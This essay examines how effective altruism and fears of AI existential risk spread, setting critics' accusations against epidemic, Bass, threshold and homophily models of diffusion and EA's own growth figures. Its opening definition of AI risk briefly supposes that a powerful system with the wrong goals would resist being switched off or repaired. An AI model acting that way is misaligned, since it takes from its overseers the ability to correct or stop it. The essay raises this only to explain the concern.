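# The spread of effective altruism and AI existential-risk ideas: contagion, ideological fit, mainstreaming and inoculation

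## What does it mean to call these ideas contagious?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that took shape in Oxford. It uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts that the movement's founders set up Giving What We Can in 2009 to help people identify the most effective charities and commit a substantial part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, followed two years later. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill became the movement's best-known advocate, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz became one of its largest donors.

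Longtermism is one of two other ideas that developed alongside the movement. It is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists hold that future lives matter as much as present ones. Since trillions of people may yet be born, they regard human extinction as a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

AI existential risk (AI x-risk) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. The usual argument starts from the possibility that developers will build extremely powerful systems before they know how to make them do what people want. People can switch off and repair an ordinary program that malfunctions, but a powerful system with the wrong goals would have a reason to prevent this and might be able to. Much of the early writing on this danger came from the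 rationalists, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason and make decisions.

### Three ideas that come apart

A person can hold any one of these ideas without the other two. Many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, tells the news agency AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but global health and development has for years received much more money. Abi Olvera's *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) lists bednets, malaria medicine, lead-free paint and cash transfers among the things the movement has paid for. It cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that this kind of giving has saved about 340,000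 lives.

Longtermism and fear of AI also don't always go together. A longtermist may think engineered pandemics or nuclear war are a greater threat. And someone who expects dangerous AI within thirty years doesn't need a theory about trillions of future people to be alarmed, because the danger would fall on people alive today. The writer Ozy Brennan argues similarly in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people who disagree about whether to put AI or climate change first mostly disagree about facts rather than philosophy.

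People can also fear AI without knowing anything about EA. Olvera reports that many people now enter AI safety work because they care about AI, and that the field is in practice becoming a separate movement. She is an insider describing her own circles, so her report is testimony rather than a count. The wider public has even less connection to EA. For years the extinction claim circulated mainly among AI researchers and on EA forums, but Fortune (2026) linked its arrival in mainstream politics to a viral resignation and an audience of over 100 million accounts on X. Most of those people had probably not come across effective altruism first.

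### Who makes the accusation

The critics come from different directions, and they do not all accuse the movement of the same thing.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that a funded network pushed extinction fears into the mainstream. She made the case in Techdirt's *2023*, an end-of-year review of AI coverage, and centred it on two open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Later that year the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both letters drew heavy coverage, and calls for a moratorium then spread from the press through lobbying into politicians' talking points. Weiss-Blatt attributed this to a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine", to which EA organisations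 had given half a billion dollars since 2014. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she extended her criticism to two overlapping movements, rationality and effective altruism, and faulted journalists for quoting their warnings without mentioning either movement.

By late 2025 the argument had reached the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, cited Weiss-Blatt's research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). By then she put a small circle of donors' spending on AI x-risk at more than $1 billion. In September 2026, senior administration figures began attacking EA by name, as described in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

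Weiss-Blatt's useful material on funding, which draws on the organisations' own public data, shows that people tried to spread the idea and had money to do it with. It doesn't show that their efforts produced the public fear, and her own articles contain several other possible causes. A *New York Times* columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot in February 2023, and it became one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. A *Guardian* writer said that his piece on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as its best-case companion. One of the journalists she interviewed pointed out that everyone has grown up watching films about AI taking over the world. The funding is also less orderly than the word "machine" suggests. By her account, Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the institute behind the pause letter, yet he is not one of the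 three people she names as the movements' biggest funders. One of those three, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, did co-found the institute.

*Will AI wipe out humanity?*, a Fast Company Middle East commentary written soon after the extinction statement, puts the thesis most bluntly, saying that the story of AI annihilation "was engineered by two interrelated movements with slightly cultish tendencies". Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had become EA's largest funder, fell in a fraud scandal in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. The commentary suggests that the movement then hoped to repair its reputation by proving itself right about AI. But it also grants that most effective altruists are sincerely alarmed and that their arguments deserve a hearing.

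The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a historical argument. Their acronym TESCREAL joins seven outlooks:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human abilities
- extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and creating posthuman minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create superhuman intelligence in the medium term
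- cosmism, a near-synonym of extropianism
- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism

Their subject is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could take on almost any task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, quotes their thesis that the framework behind much of that race "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their reasoning. They read the writings of leading figures, histories of eugenics and transhumanism, and reporting on the financial ties between organisations. They conclude that the seven ideologies share an ancestry, overlapping communities, a belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom, discriminatory attitudes (including a preoccupation with IQ), and the backing of very rich men in technology.

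Replying to Torres and Gebru, Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it accelerated, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely decide it. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Reading prominent figures makes this mistake easy, because it can establish where ideas came from but is a poor guide to what thousands of less prominent people believe. Torres and Gebru also accept that not everyone working towards AGI holds these worldviews, but they maintain that the worldviews drive the race to build it. They may be right, but a survey finding few believers would then not count against their claim.

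Torres, a former insider, also calls EA a cult. According to Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres spent about a decade promoting longtermism as a "true believer". In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) points to MacAskill's mentoring of Bankman-Fried, to leaders who advertised their modesty while spending lavishly, and to the purchase of an Oxfordshire manor for $18.5 million. The psychologist Steven Pinker, once an admirer, said that EA "became cultish" when it began paying people to worry about AI. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* also mentions a report of sexual harassment in the movement's group houses. These accusations are serious, but most of them concern the honesty and conduct of people with power and bear much less on how ordinary members came to their beliefs, which is the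 part of the cult charge that matters for contagion.

Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, is gentler, and has friends among the people he criticises. He thinks arguing about who belongs to EA is a waste of time. He writes instead about an "EA formation", which includes anyone shaped by a recognisable set of ideas and methods and runs through philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. He thinks its characteristic weakness is that its people handle uncertainty well inside a model, such as whether to be 60% or 80% confident, but badly when the doubt is about the model itself, such as what counts as value or who sets the priorities. He adds that they have an unusually strong urge to act on their conclusions.

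Rao's boundary is probably a better guide to influence than a membership list, but it is awkward to use for measurement. An engineer at an AI company who has never given to an EA charity or attended an EA conference may well fall inside Rao's formation but outside the movement Robinson describes, so the idea will seem to have spread much further on Rao's definition. The reasoning could also become circular. If worrying about AI counts as the sign that EA ideas have shaped someone, then everyone who worries about AI will count as influenced by EA, whatever the history.

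These critics contradict one another. Weiss-Blatt sees the people who build AI and the people who warn of doom as opponents, with the second group obstructing the first. Torres and Gebru put both groups in one bundle and blame it for the building of AI. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which Yudkowsky also wants.

### A question or a creed?

Effective altruists usually answer that their movement has no doctrine to spread. Olvera describes EA as a set of questions to ask about any project meant to do good: how many people would benefit, whether others are already dealing with the problem, whether the work would go ahead without the movement's money, and whether it holds up under testing. She describes those who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50% as a loud minority, and notes that MacAskill found the arguments of their best-known book, *If Anyone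 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disappointing. A participant at the movement's New York conference in October 2026 told AFP that EA is based on values, not identity. The movement has no leader or official spokesperson, eNCA reported, and Robinson's organisation supports it without directing it.

This is a fairly good reply to the idea that there is a single command structure. Fortune (2025) observed that Weiss-Blatt's own map of the field contains hundreds of separate groups that use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. Brennan adds that every social movement does most of what Torres finds sinister, such as fundraising, courting influential people and advising members on how to talk to journalists.

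It is a weaker answer to Rao. Asking which cause helps the most people per dollar already assumes that causes can be compared that way, which many moral traditions would reject. The answer also doesn't rule out contagion, since people can pick up a method or a habit of asking certain questions from their friends, just as they pick up a belief.

### Four claims inside one accusation

Social contagion means that a person adopts a belief or behaviour because people they are in contact with hold it. The word describes a route and passes no verdict on truth. A pupil who learns from a teacher that the Earth orbits the Sun has caught a belief from another person, and so has a pupil who picks up a baseless rumour from the same teacher. To call AI x-risk contagious therefore leaves open whether AI is dangerous. (Whether the way an idea spreads is ever evidence about its truth is a separate problem.)

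"Contagion", "cult" and "engineered panic" also mean different things. A contagion can spread without anyone planning it, but an engineered panic requires a planner and a way to reach a large audience. A cult keeps its existing members but may convince hardly anyone outside. The three terms involve four separate claims, and any one of them could be true even if the other three are false.

Calling these ideas contagious can mean that they pass from person to person. The most famous case is a lunch in 2012 at which, in Torres's account, MacAskill persuaded the young Bankman-Fried to take a lucrative job so that he could give more away. But Bankman-Fried was already an idealistic student with an interest in animal rights, so he was already sympathetic to some of these ideas. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leadership of at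 least four of the five biggest AI companies. Not all of his examples involve personal contact, since an OpenAI co-founder attended a rationalist workshop but Musk read a book.

A second claim is that the ideas take hold where they fit what people already value, want or find natural. Critics disagree about what makes them fit. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they already wanted to build. Fast Company Middle East offers a milder explanation, that people who spend their days optimising metrics take easily to philanthropy that also optimises metrics. If Gyauch-Lewis is right, EA should appeal most to the rich, whereas under the milder explanation it should appeal just as much to a poorly paid statistician.

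Another claim is that AI x-risk became mainstream because the movement spread it. This causal claim depends on whether the public would have come to fear AI anyway, once ChatGPT and its successors arrived, if EA had never existed. Some of the movement's supporters agree with its opponents that EA made the difference. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference, told AFP that without the EA pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even today, and Sacks, an opponent, could agree. Neither man has a comparison case to support this view, and both have reasons to rate the movement's influence highly.

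The last claim is that the public can be protected against the ideas. Weiss-Blatt calls an informed public the "best defense" against both inflated promises and paralysing fear, and wants journalists to report who is issuing a warning, what framework shaped it and who pays for the work. Rao wants a different kind of protection, in which other institutions check and balance the EA formation as its power grows. That could work without changing any reader's mind, whereas Weiss-Blatt's proposal depends on how readers respond. They might discount a warning once they learn who funded it, or they might keep worrying, and only an experiment could show which.

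## How do ideas spread through networks, and how can contagion be told from its lookalikes?

Epidemiologists model an outbreak by sorting a population into groups and tracking how people move between them. In the simplest version, susceptible people could catch the disease, infected people have it and can pass it on, and recovered people no longer can. Since the 1950s, researchers have adapted such models to rumours and ideas. In these versions, infected people hold an idea and talk about it, and recovered people have lost interest. Applied to effective altruism or the fear of AI, the model makes "contagious" a claim about quantities that researchers could in principle measure.

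### The infection model

The central quantity is the reproduction number, R. It is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is still susceptible. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, list the three things it mainly depends on: how often an infected person meets susceptible people, how likely each meeting is to pass the infection on, and how long the person stays infectious. In the simplest case R is their product:

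R = contacts per year × chance of transmission per contact × years of infectiousness

Suppose that a convert to some idea has 20 conversations a year with receptive people, that 2% of these conversations persuade the listener, and that the convert keeps talking about the idea for four years. R is then 20 × 0.02 × 4 = 1.6. Ten converts produce 16 more, who produce about 26, and the idea spreads. If converts lose interest after two years instead of four, R falls to 0.8. Ten converts then produce eight, who produce about six, and the idea dies out after reaching some 50 people. (These figures are invented. Nobody has measured them for EA or AI x-risk.)

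An idea with an R of 1.6 doesn't keep growing at that pace, because converts increasingly find themselves talking to people who already agree. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, a paper on epidemics, gives a short derivation of where the growth stops. Call the share of receptive people whom the idea eventually reaches z. Each of them passes it on R times on average, counting the times when the listener has already caught it. Spread over the whole receptive population, that makes Rz transmissions per person. If they land at random, the chance that a given person receives none is e^(−Rz). The people who receive none are the ones whom the idea never reaches, so:

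z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Repeated substitution solves this equation. With R at 1.6, putting z = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.80, putting 0.80 back in gives 0.72, and the answer settles at about 0.64. The idea therefore reaches roughly 64% of receptive people. If 3% of conversations succeeded instead of 2%, R would be 2.4 and the share would be about 88%, while at 1% the idea would die out.

The 64% figure applies only to receptive people. If only one person in fifty is receptive, 64% of them is about 1.3% of the public. An idea can therefore be highly contagious within a small group and almost unknown outside it.

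Delamater and colleagues stress that R does not measure speed, since an outbreak with an R of 1.6 could play out over days or decades. R also depends on how people live and mix, so it is not a fixed property of the germ. One review found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. EA would presumably have a different R among Oxford philosophy students than among Texan oil workers, so no single R can describe how contagious it is.

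Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted several infection models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a way of organising difficult physics calculations that came into use in the late 1940s. The researchers went through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page, counting authors who used the diagrams. Their simplest model gave best-fitting values of R of about 12 for the United States, 50 for Japan and 6 for the Soviet Union. The yearly rate of adoption was not especially high, but these values are high because physicists went on using the diagrams for years, so each had a long time to teach others.

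The study also shows how little a growth curve can establish. When Bettencourt and colleagues added a learning period to the model and fitted it to the same data, their best estimate for Japan rose from 50 to 150. Their most elaborate model included sceptics, who drew newcomers away from the idea and so had the same mathematical effect as vaccination. It fitted the first six years equally well whether the diagrams or the sceptics eventually won. The good evidence that physicists learned the diagrams from one another came from letters, lecture notes and interviews, which one of the researchers, the historian David Kaiser, had used to work out who learned from whom. Almost every early user had dealt repeatedly with other users first.

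Ideas differ from germs in ways the equations leave out. People avoid germs, but they seek out ideas and write them down. The mind also has nothing like an immune system to clear an idea, so someone may drop it for years and then return to it.

### Outside influence and imitation

In the infection model people catch an idea only from other people who have it. Much of what people believe comes from newspapers, films and advertisements, which reach many people at once. This is broadcast diffusion, and the Bass model adds it to the picture. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven products, for which it predicted the peak of sales well. Its equation is:

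new adopters per year = (K − N) × (a + bN)

K is the number of people who might ever adopt, and N is the number who already have. The term a stands for outside influence, which stays constant however many people have adopted, and bN stands for imitation, which grows with the number of adopters.

With 10,000 potential adopters, a at 0.01 and b at 0.00004, outside influence brings in about 100 people in the first year, when there is almost nobody to imitate. Once 2,000 have adopted, 8,000 remain, and the yearly total is 8,000 × (0.01 + 0.00004 × 2,000), or 720, of whom 80 come from outside influence and 640 from imitation. Outside influence alone produces a curve that is steepest at the start and then flattens, while imitation produces an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, rises quickly and then levels off.

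An S-shaped curve does not prove imitation, because other causes can produce the same shape. Sales of a new appliance may accelerate because its price falls, and worry about AI may accelerate because the systems improve or because newspapers cover them more each year. An analyst who leaves these causes out of the equation will get a large value of b even without imitation. A rising count of EA pledges or conference-goers is weak evidence of imitation for the same reason.

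### When one exposure is not enough

The infection and Bass models treat every exposure alike, so a tenth conversation has the same chance of success as a first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed instead that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before they will. In a crowd of 100, one person might riot unprompted, another once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first rioter sets off the next, and eventually all 100 riot. But if the person whose threshold is one had a threshold of two instead, the first rioter would riot alone. The two crowds hold almost identical attitudes, so the size of a movement can be a poor guide to how persuasive people find its ideas.

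People may have thresholds because they dislike standing out, find an activity more worthwhile when others join in, or treat other people's choices as evidence, which can start an information cascade.

Network researchers draw a related distinction between simple contagions, such as a cold or a piece of news, which need only one exposure, and complex contagions, which need reinforcement from several people. Each kind should spread best in a different sort of network. News spreads slowly through a tight cluster of friends, because they keep repeating it to each other, and it travels further through a tie to a stranger in another city. But the cluster is good for reinforcement, because several friends can urge the same thing on one person.

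Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested this by building the networks himself. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies", whom they could not contact. He randomly assigned each person to either a clustered network, in which neighbours shared buddies, or one with randomly shuffled links. When someone registered for an online health forum, which outsiders could not see, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. Centola ran six matched pairs of networks for three weeks each.

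Registration reached an average of 53.77% of people in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third email added a smaller boost. Those who joined after more than one email also seemed more committed. Fewer than 15% of people who joined after one email returned to the forum, compared with over 30% after two and 40% after three. This comparison is weaker than the main result because people who register only after a second or third invitation may differ from those who accept the first.

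Registering for a free website is easy, and Centola expected more demanding behaviours to need more reinforcement. If he is right, news of AI x-risk might spread as a simple contagion, while decisions to change careers over it or give away a tenth of one's income spread as complex ones. EA's local groups and shared houses would then be well suited to spreading commitment but badly suited to reaching the general public. This extrapolates from an experiment whose participants were strangers who never spoke to each other.

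Thresholds also imply tipping points, at which a committed minority becomes large enough to turn the majority. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

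In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. Most of the others switched to it in the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%. In one pair of groups, the attempt to change the name failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be a universal threshold at which a minority can convert the rest of a population. Their participants had no attachment to either name and were paid to agree. Someone who worries about AI gains little by matching a stranger's opinion and may have strong reasons for their own. The experiment is more relevant to settings where people need each other's cooperation, such as a university department or company deciding what counts as a respectable topic.

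### Homophily and shared surroundings

Centola's experiments could isolate influence because he decided who was connected to whom. In ordinary life people choose their friends, and they tend to choose people like themselves (homophily). Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the difficulty with a question parents have long asked: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? They list reasons why a boy called Ian might say yes. Joey's example may have inspired him, or Joey may have given him a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. The boys may be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met in a club for thrill-seekers. They may have met through a love of roller-coasters, which came from a reckless streak that nobody recorded. Or the bridge may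 be collapsing, which would give both boys a good reason to jump.

If Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does, restraining Joey would have stopped Ian only if Joey's behaviour, or a parasite Ian caught from him, was the cause. When two friends both fear AI, the cause is similarly unclear. One may have persuaded the other, or they may have met at a rationalist event because both were already worried. A shared taste for abstract argument may have led each to the idea separately, or they may have tried the same chatbot in the same month.

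Contagion is hardest to identify when friends share a trait that nobody recorded, such as recklessness. Suppose Joey and Ian are friends, and Joey took up an idea last year. That is evidence about Joey's temperament and, because friends tend to be alike, about Ian's too. Ian's temperament affects whether he will take up the idea this year, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if the two never discuss the subject. Shalizi and Thomas prove that researchers cannot in general distinguish this from contagion, even with a complete record of who knows whom and who adopted what and when. They also need either strong assumptions about how the variables are related or a measurement of the hidden trait, or at least of the part that shapes friendships or behaviour.

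Evidence from one-sided friendships does not prove contagion, because a hidden trait can produce the same pattern. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used such friendships in 2007 to argue that obesity spreads among friends. They reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people 5,000 times, with a hidden trait and no influence, and in about 77% of the runs the results still leaned in the direction that contagion would predict. The simulation does not measure how often this happens in real data.

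Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, estimated how large the error from mistaking homophily for contagion can be. They followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger after the company launched a mobile application, Yahoo! Go, in July 2007. The application looked highly contagious at first, because the percentage of contacts who had adopted it was five times as high for adopters as for other users, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other.

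The researchers then paired each user who had an adopter friend with a user who had none but was equally likely to have one, based on 46 recorded characteristics such as age, location and the kinds of page they read. In an early comparison, people with an adopter friend had seemed nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users. Compared with matched users, they were about three times as likely. Over the whole period, homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion, and influence could account for at most 49.8% of the adoptions by people with adopter friends. Methods that ignored homophily overestimated influence by 300% to 700%.

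In this study, the overestimate of contagion was worst at the beginning, because early adopters resembled one another more than later ones did. In the unmatched data, each extra adopter friend also seemed to have more effect than the last, which looks like complex contagion, but that pattern disappeared after matching because close-knit groups of adopters were more alike. An observer would therefore be most likely to mistake similarity for contagion in the early years of EA in Oxford and of the rationalists in California.

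Even 49.8% may be too high. Aral and colleagues call it an upper bound, since friends might have seen the same advertisements or shared tastes that the data missed. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) matched people on preferences inferred from their earlier choices. This reduced the apparent influence of peers more than matching on other observable characteristics did. These figures don't carry over to beliefs about AI, since adopting a phone application is different from coming to fear extinction. But they are a good reason not to assume that most of a cluster came from persuasion.

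Homophily can also make contagion look like ideological fit. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who had a fixed social trait and mostly befriended others who shared it. Each person started with a choice made by coin toss, and people then copied randomly chosen friends. The trait had no effect on the choice but soon predicted it, because each cluster of similar people had drifted towards one option. In one run the association later reversed. So a survey finding that effective altruists are unusually likely to have studied philosophy or computing would not show that those subjects make people receptive. The idea may have started among a few people with those backgrounds and spread through their friendships.

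### The case of the missing advertisements

A famous study of doctors shows how broadcast can look like contagion. In *Medical Innovation*, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel examined how physicians began prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline in the 1950s, and later writers often cited the study as evidence that doctors had picked up the habit from colleagues. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, reanalysed the data and concluded that contagion was not the dominant factor. Drug companies had also marketed tetracycline aggressively. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, added advertising data that the earlier analyses lacked, and when they controlled for marketing, the contagion effects disappeared.

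Doctors can still influence each other. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a later study of physicians in Manhattan, found a contagion effect after controlling for individual salespeople, other marketing and local conditions. It estimated that contagion increased the effect of marketing on adoption by about 11%. But the tetracycline case shows that a study can find contagion because it left out a broadcaster. For AI x-risk, the omitted broadcasters could include newspapers, films, podcasts, the companies' own executives and the funded campaigns that Weiss-Blatt describes.

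### Copied or rebuilt?

All these models assume that what spreads does not change as it passes from person to person. The comparison with disease is ancient, and people have often reserved it for ideas they disliked. Shalizi and Thomas note that Pliny the Younger, writing to the emperor Trajan in about 110, called Christianity a "contagious superstition".

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the comparison its best-known modern form in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a belief, that people pass on by imitation. Memes compete for attention and memory much as genes compete for survival. The ones that people copy most become common, whether or not they are true or benefit the people who hold them. A memetic account of longtermism would look for what makes people remember and repeat it.

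The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *Explaining Culture* (1996), objected that people rarely copy ideas. Listeners work out a meaning from the words they hear, using knowledge, interests and habits they already have. In a later essay he compared two drawings that pass along a chain of people, each of whom copies the last version. An irregular scribble changes a little every time until it is unrecognisable, but a five-pointed star survives because each person recognises it, already knows what a star looks like, and corrects the previous person's slips by drawing a proper one.

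Dawkins answered that people who learn to fold a paper boat copy the instructions and ignore the accidental creases, so the instructions can pass intact from one learner to the next. Sperber replied that learners can't see the instructions in someone else's movements. They have to infer what the other person intends, which again draws on what they already know.

Sperber's account seems to fit complicated arguments better than memetics does. Someone who hears that AI could cause human extinction may reconstruct the claim as the argument about systems with the wrong goals, or as the robot uprising from a film they saw as a child. A pollster would count both as the same belief. Memetics does better with slogans and jargon, which people repeat word for word, sometimes without understanding them.

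Sperber's objection is compatible with contagion, since a conversation can still prompt a listener to rebuild the idea. But it changes how to read the 2% in the infection model, which is an average and might combine a few listeners who find the idea obvious as soon as they hear it with many who never will. In that case, fit and contagion work together, and it may not be possible to say which of them spread the idea.

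### A checklist

Evidence about individuals is more useful than a curve of total adoptions. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* reports that, in simulated data, which are cleaner than real records, information about a person and their immediate contacts was generally enough to tell spontaneous adoption, simple contagion and complex contagion apart, even when all three occurred in the same population. Random placement is the strongest test in the table below because it breaks the link between who people are and whom they know. People's own recollections are the weakest, since converts may forget an article they read or overstate a persuasive friend's influence. "Selection" here means that people seek out others who already think as they do.

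| Evidence | Contagion | Selection | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did people adopt the idea? | After meeting people who held it | Before meeting them | Soon after coverage or a campaign, whomever they knew |
| What happens in groups with no contact with each other? | The idea arrives at different times, following personal ties | It appears wherever there are people of the right kind | It rises in all of them at about the same time |
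| Do similar people who know no adopters take it up? | Less often | About as often | About as often, if they saw the same coverage |
| What happens when chance places someone among adopters? | They become more likely to adopt | Little changes | Little changes |
| What happens when a local advocate leaves? | Adoption nearby slows | It continues | It continues while coverage does |
| What do letters, referrals and recollections record? | A particular person who passed the idea on | A search for like-minded company | A book, broadcast or article |

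## How has effective altruism grown, and by which routes?

Effective altruists track their movement's growth carefully by surveying members, recording who opens their newsletter and asking newcomers where they first heard of EA. Most of the figures come from organisations that want EA to grow, and some first appeared in a grant application, but they include many unflattering results.

### The years of growth

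The founders took an interest in marketing early. According to Quillette, MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours team in October 2011 that they needed a name for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle", because the existing term, "do-gooder", "sucks". He and more than a dozen others tried pairing words such as "effective", "efficient" and "rational" with "altruism".

At first the movement drew heavily on people who already shared its way of thinking. In a 2014 survey of members, 39.1% had first heard of EA through LessWrong, the rationalist forum. That share later fell to single digits as other routes opened. University groups began running introductory "fellowships", in which students read and discuss EA ideas over several weeks. Books reached people who had no group nearby. Olvera read one and, months later, flew from a diplomatic posting in West Africa to California for the movement's 2017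 conference.

EA still appealed only to a minority. In 2022 its first candidate for political office, Carrick Flynn, ran in a Democratic primary in Oregon and lost. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), many Oregonians found his longtermist priorities far-fetched, even during a pandemic. The magazine described the movement as popular among "an elite slice of people in tech and politics".

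### What the FTX collapse did

eNCA reported that EA grew steadily until 2022, when the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, badly damaged it. Over the next two years, participation in most of the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately, and its newsletter lost subscribers. Robinson, who runs the Centre, later wrote that downward spirals after FTX might have threatened the movement's survival.

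In the infection model, a scandal can make listeners harder to persuade, or make members talk less or give up sooner. There is some evidence that the FTX scandal put listeners off. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which has close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults in early 2025 for a project called Pulse. Among people who knew what EA was, those who had also heard of FTX rated it 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. But so few Americans know what EA is that this comparison probably rests on several dozen people, and those who follow financial scandals may differ from the rest in other ways.

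Some members and sympathisers also became less open about their ties to EA. Robinson mentions a job candidate who had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her CV. She changed her mind after reading an April Fools' post that mocked people for calling themselves merely "adjacent" to the movement.

The scandal may not explain the whole decline. Robinson describes 2025 as the Centre's first concerted effort to expand the community since FTX, so numbers may have fallen in 2023 and 2024 partly because less effort went into recruitment. Nobody has separated the effect of reduced recruitment from the effect of the damage to EA's reputation.

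The wider public seems to have barely connected the scandal with EA. Rethink Priorities found no dramatic rise in awareness of EA between May 2022 and October 2023, although Bankman-Fried was in the news around the world. By early 2025, 20% of US adults said they had heard of Bankman-Fried, and about 1% could explain EA. The scandal therefore probably did most of its harm among members and the people they hoped to recruit.

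### Counting the recovery

The Centre sorts the people who use its programmes by how deeply they are involved. Every level grew in 2025.

| Level | Examples of what counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Viewing three pages of the main website, or clicking a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Engaged | Finishing an online course, or attending a regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
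| Committing | Attending EA Global, the selective main conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| In high-impact roles | Taking a job that the Centre considers high-impact after using its programmes | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

The Centre aimed for growth of 7.5% to 10% and achieved 20% to 25%, while its like-for-like spending rose by 0.4%. The result for high-impact roles is less certain than the others because the Centre lost its source of data in November and extrapolated to the end of the year.

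These figures don't show what share of the people who explore EA become engaged. The 10,000 engaged people are about 17% of the 58,000, which include them because anyone who qualifies for a higher level also counts towards the levels below it. But the engaged people of 2025 may have started exploring many years earlier. If 50,000 newcomers explored EA every year, and 1% of them became engaged and stayed engaged for ten years, a typical year would have 5,000 engaged people in a total of 54,500. That is about 9%, although the conversion rate was 1%. To measure conversion, the Centre would have to follow one year's newcomers and count how many became engaged.

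The counts also cover only the Centre's own programmes, and much of the growth came from offering more of them. The Centre held three introductory summits in 2024 and nine in 2025. Total attendance rose from 409 to 1,095, but average attendance per summit fell slightly. Attendance at virtual events more than doubled after the Centre launched a large new one. The Centre also rewrote its welcome emails and promoted EA Global more heavily.

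Activity on the EA Forum, where members talk to one another without much prompting, barely changed. The number of people logging in rose by 1%, and the number who both read widely and posted or commented fell from 1,809 to 1,798. If members had been spreading new enthusiasm to their friends, some of it would probably have shown up there. The comparison is imperfect because the Centre had cut the forum's staff from about five to two, according to *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a post by the team's former head. Still, the recovery seems to be due much more to organisers than to the idea spreading by itself.

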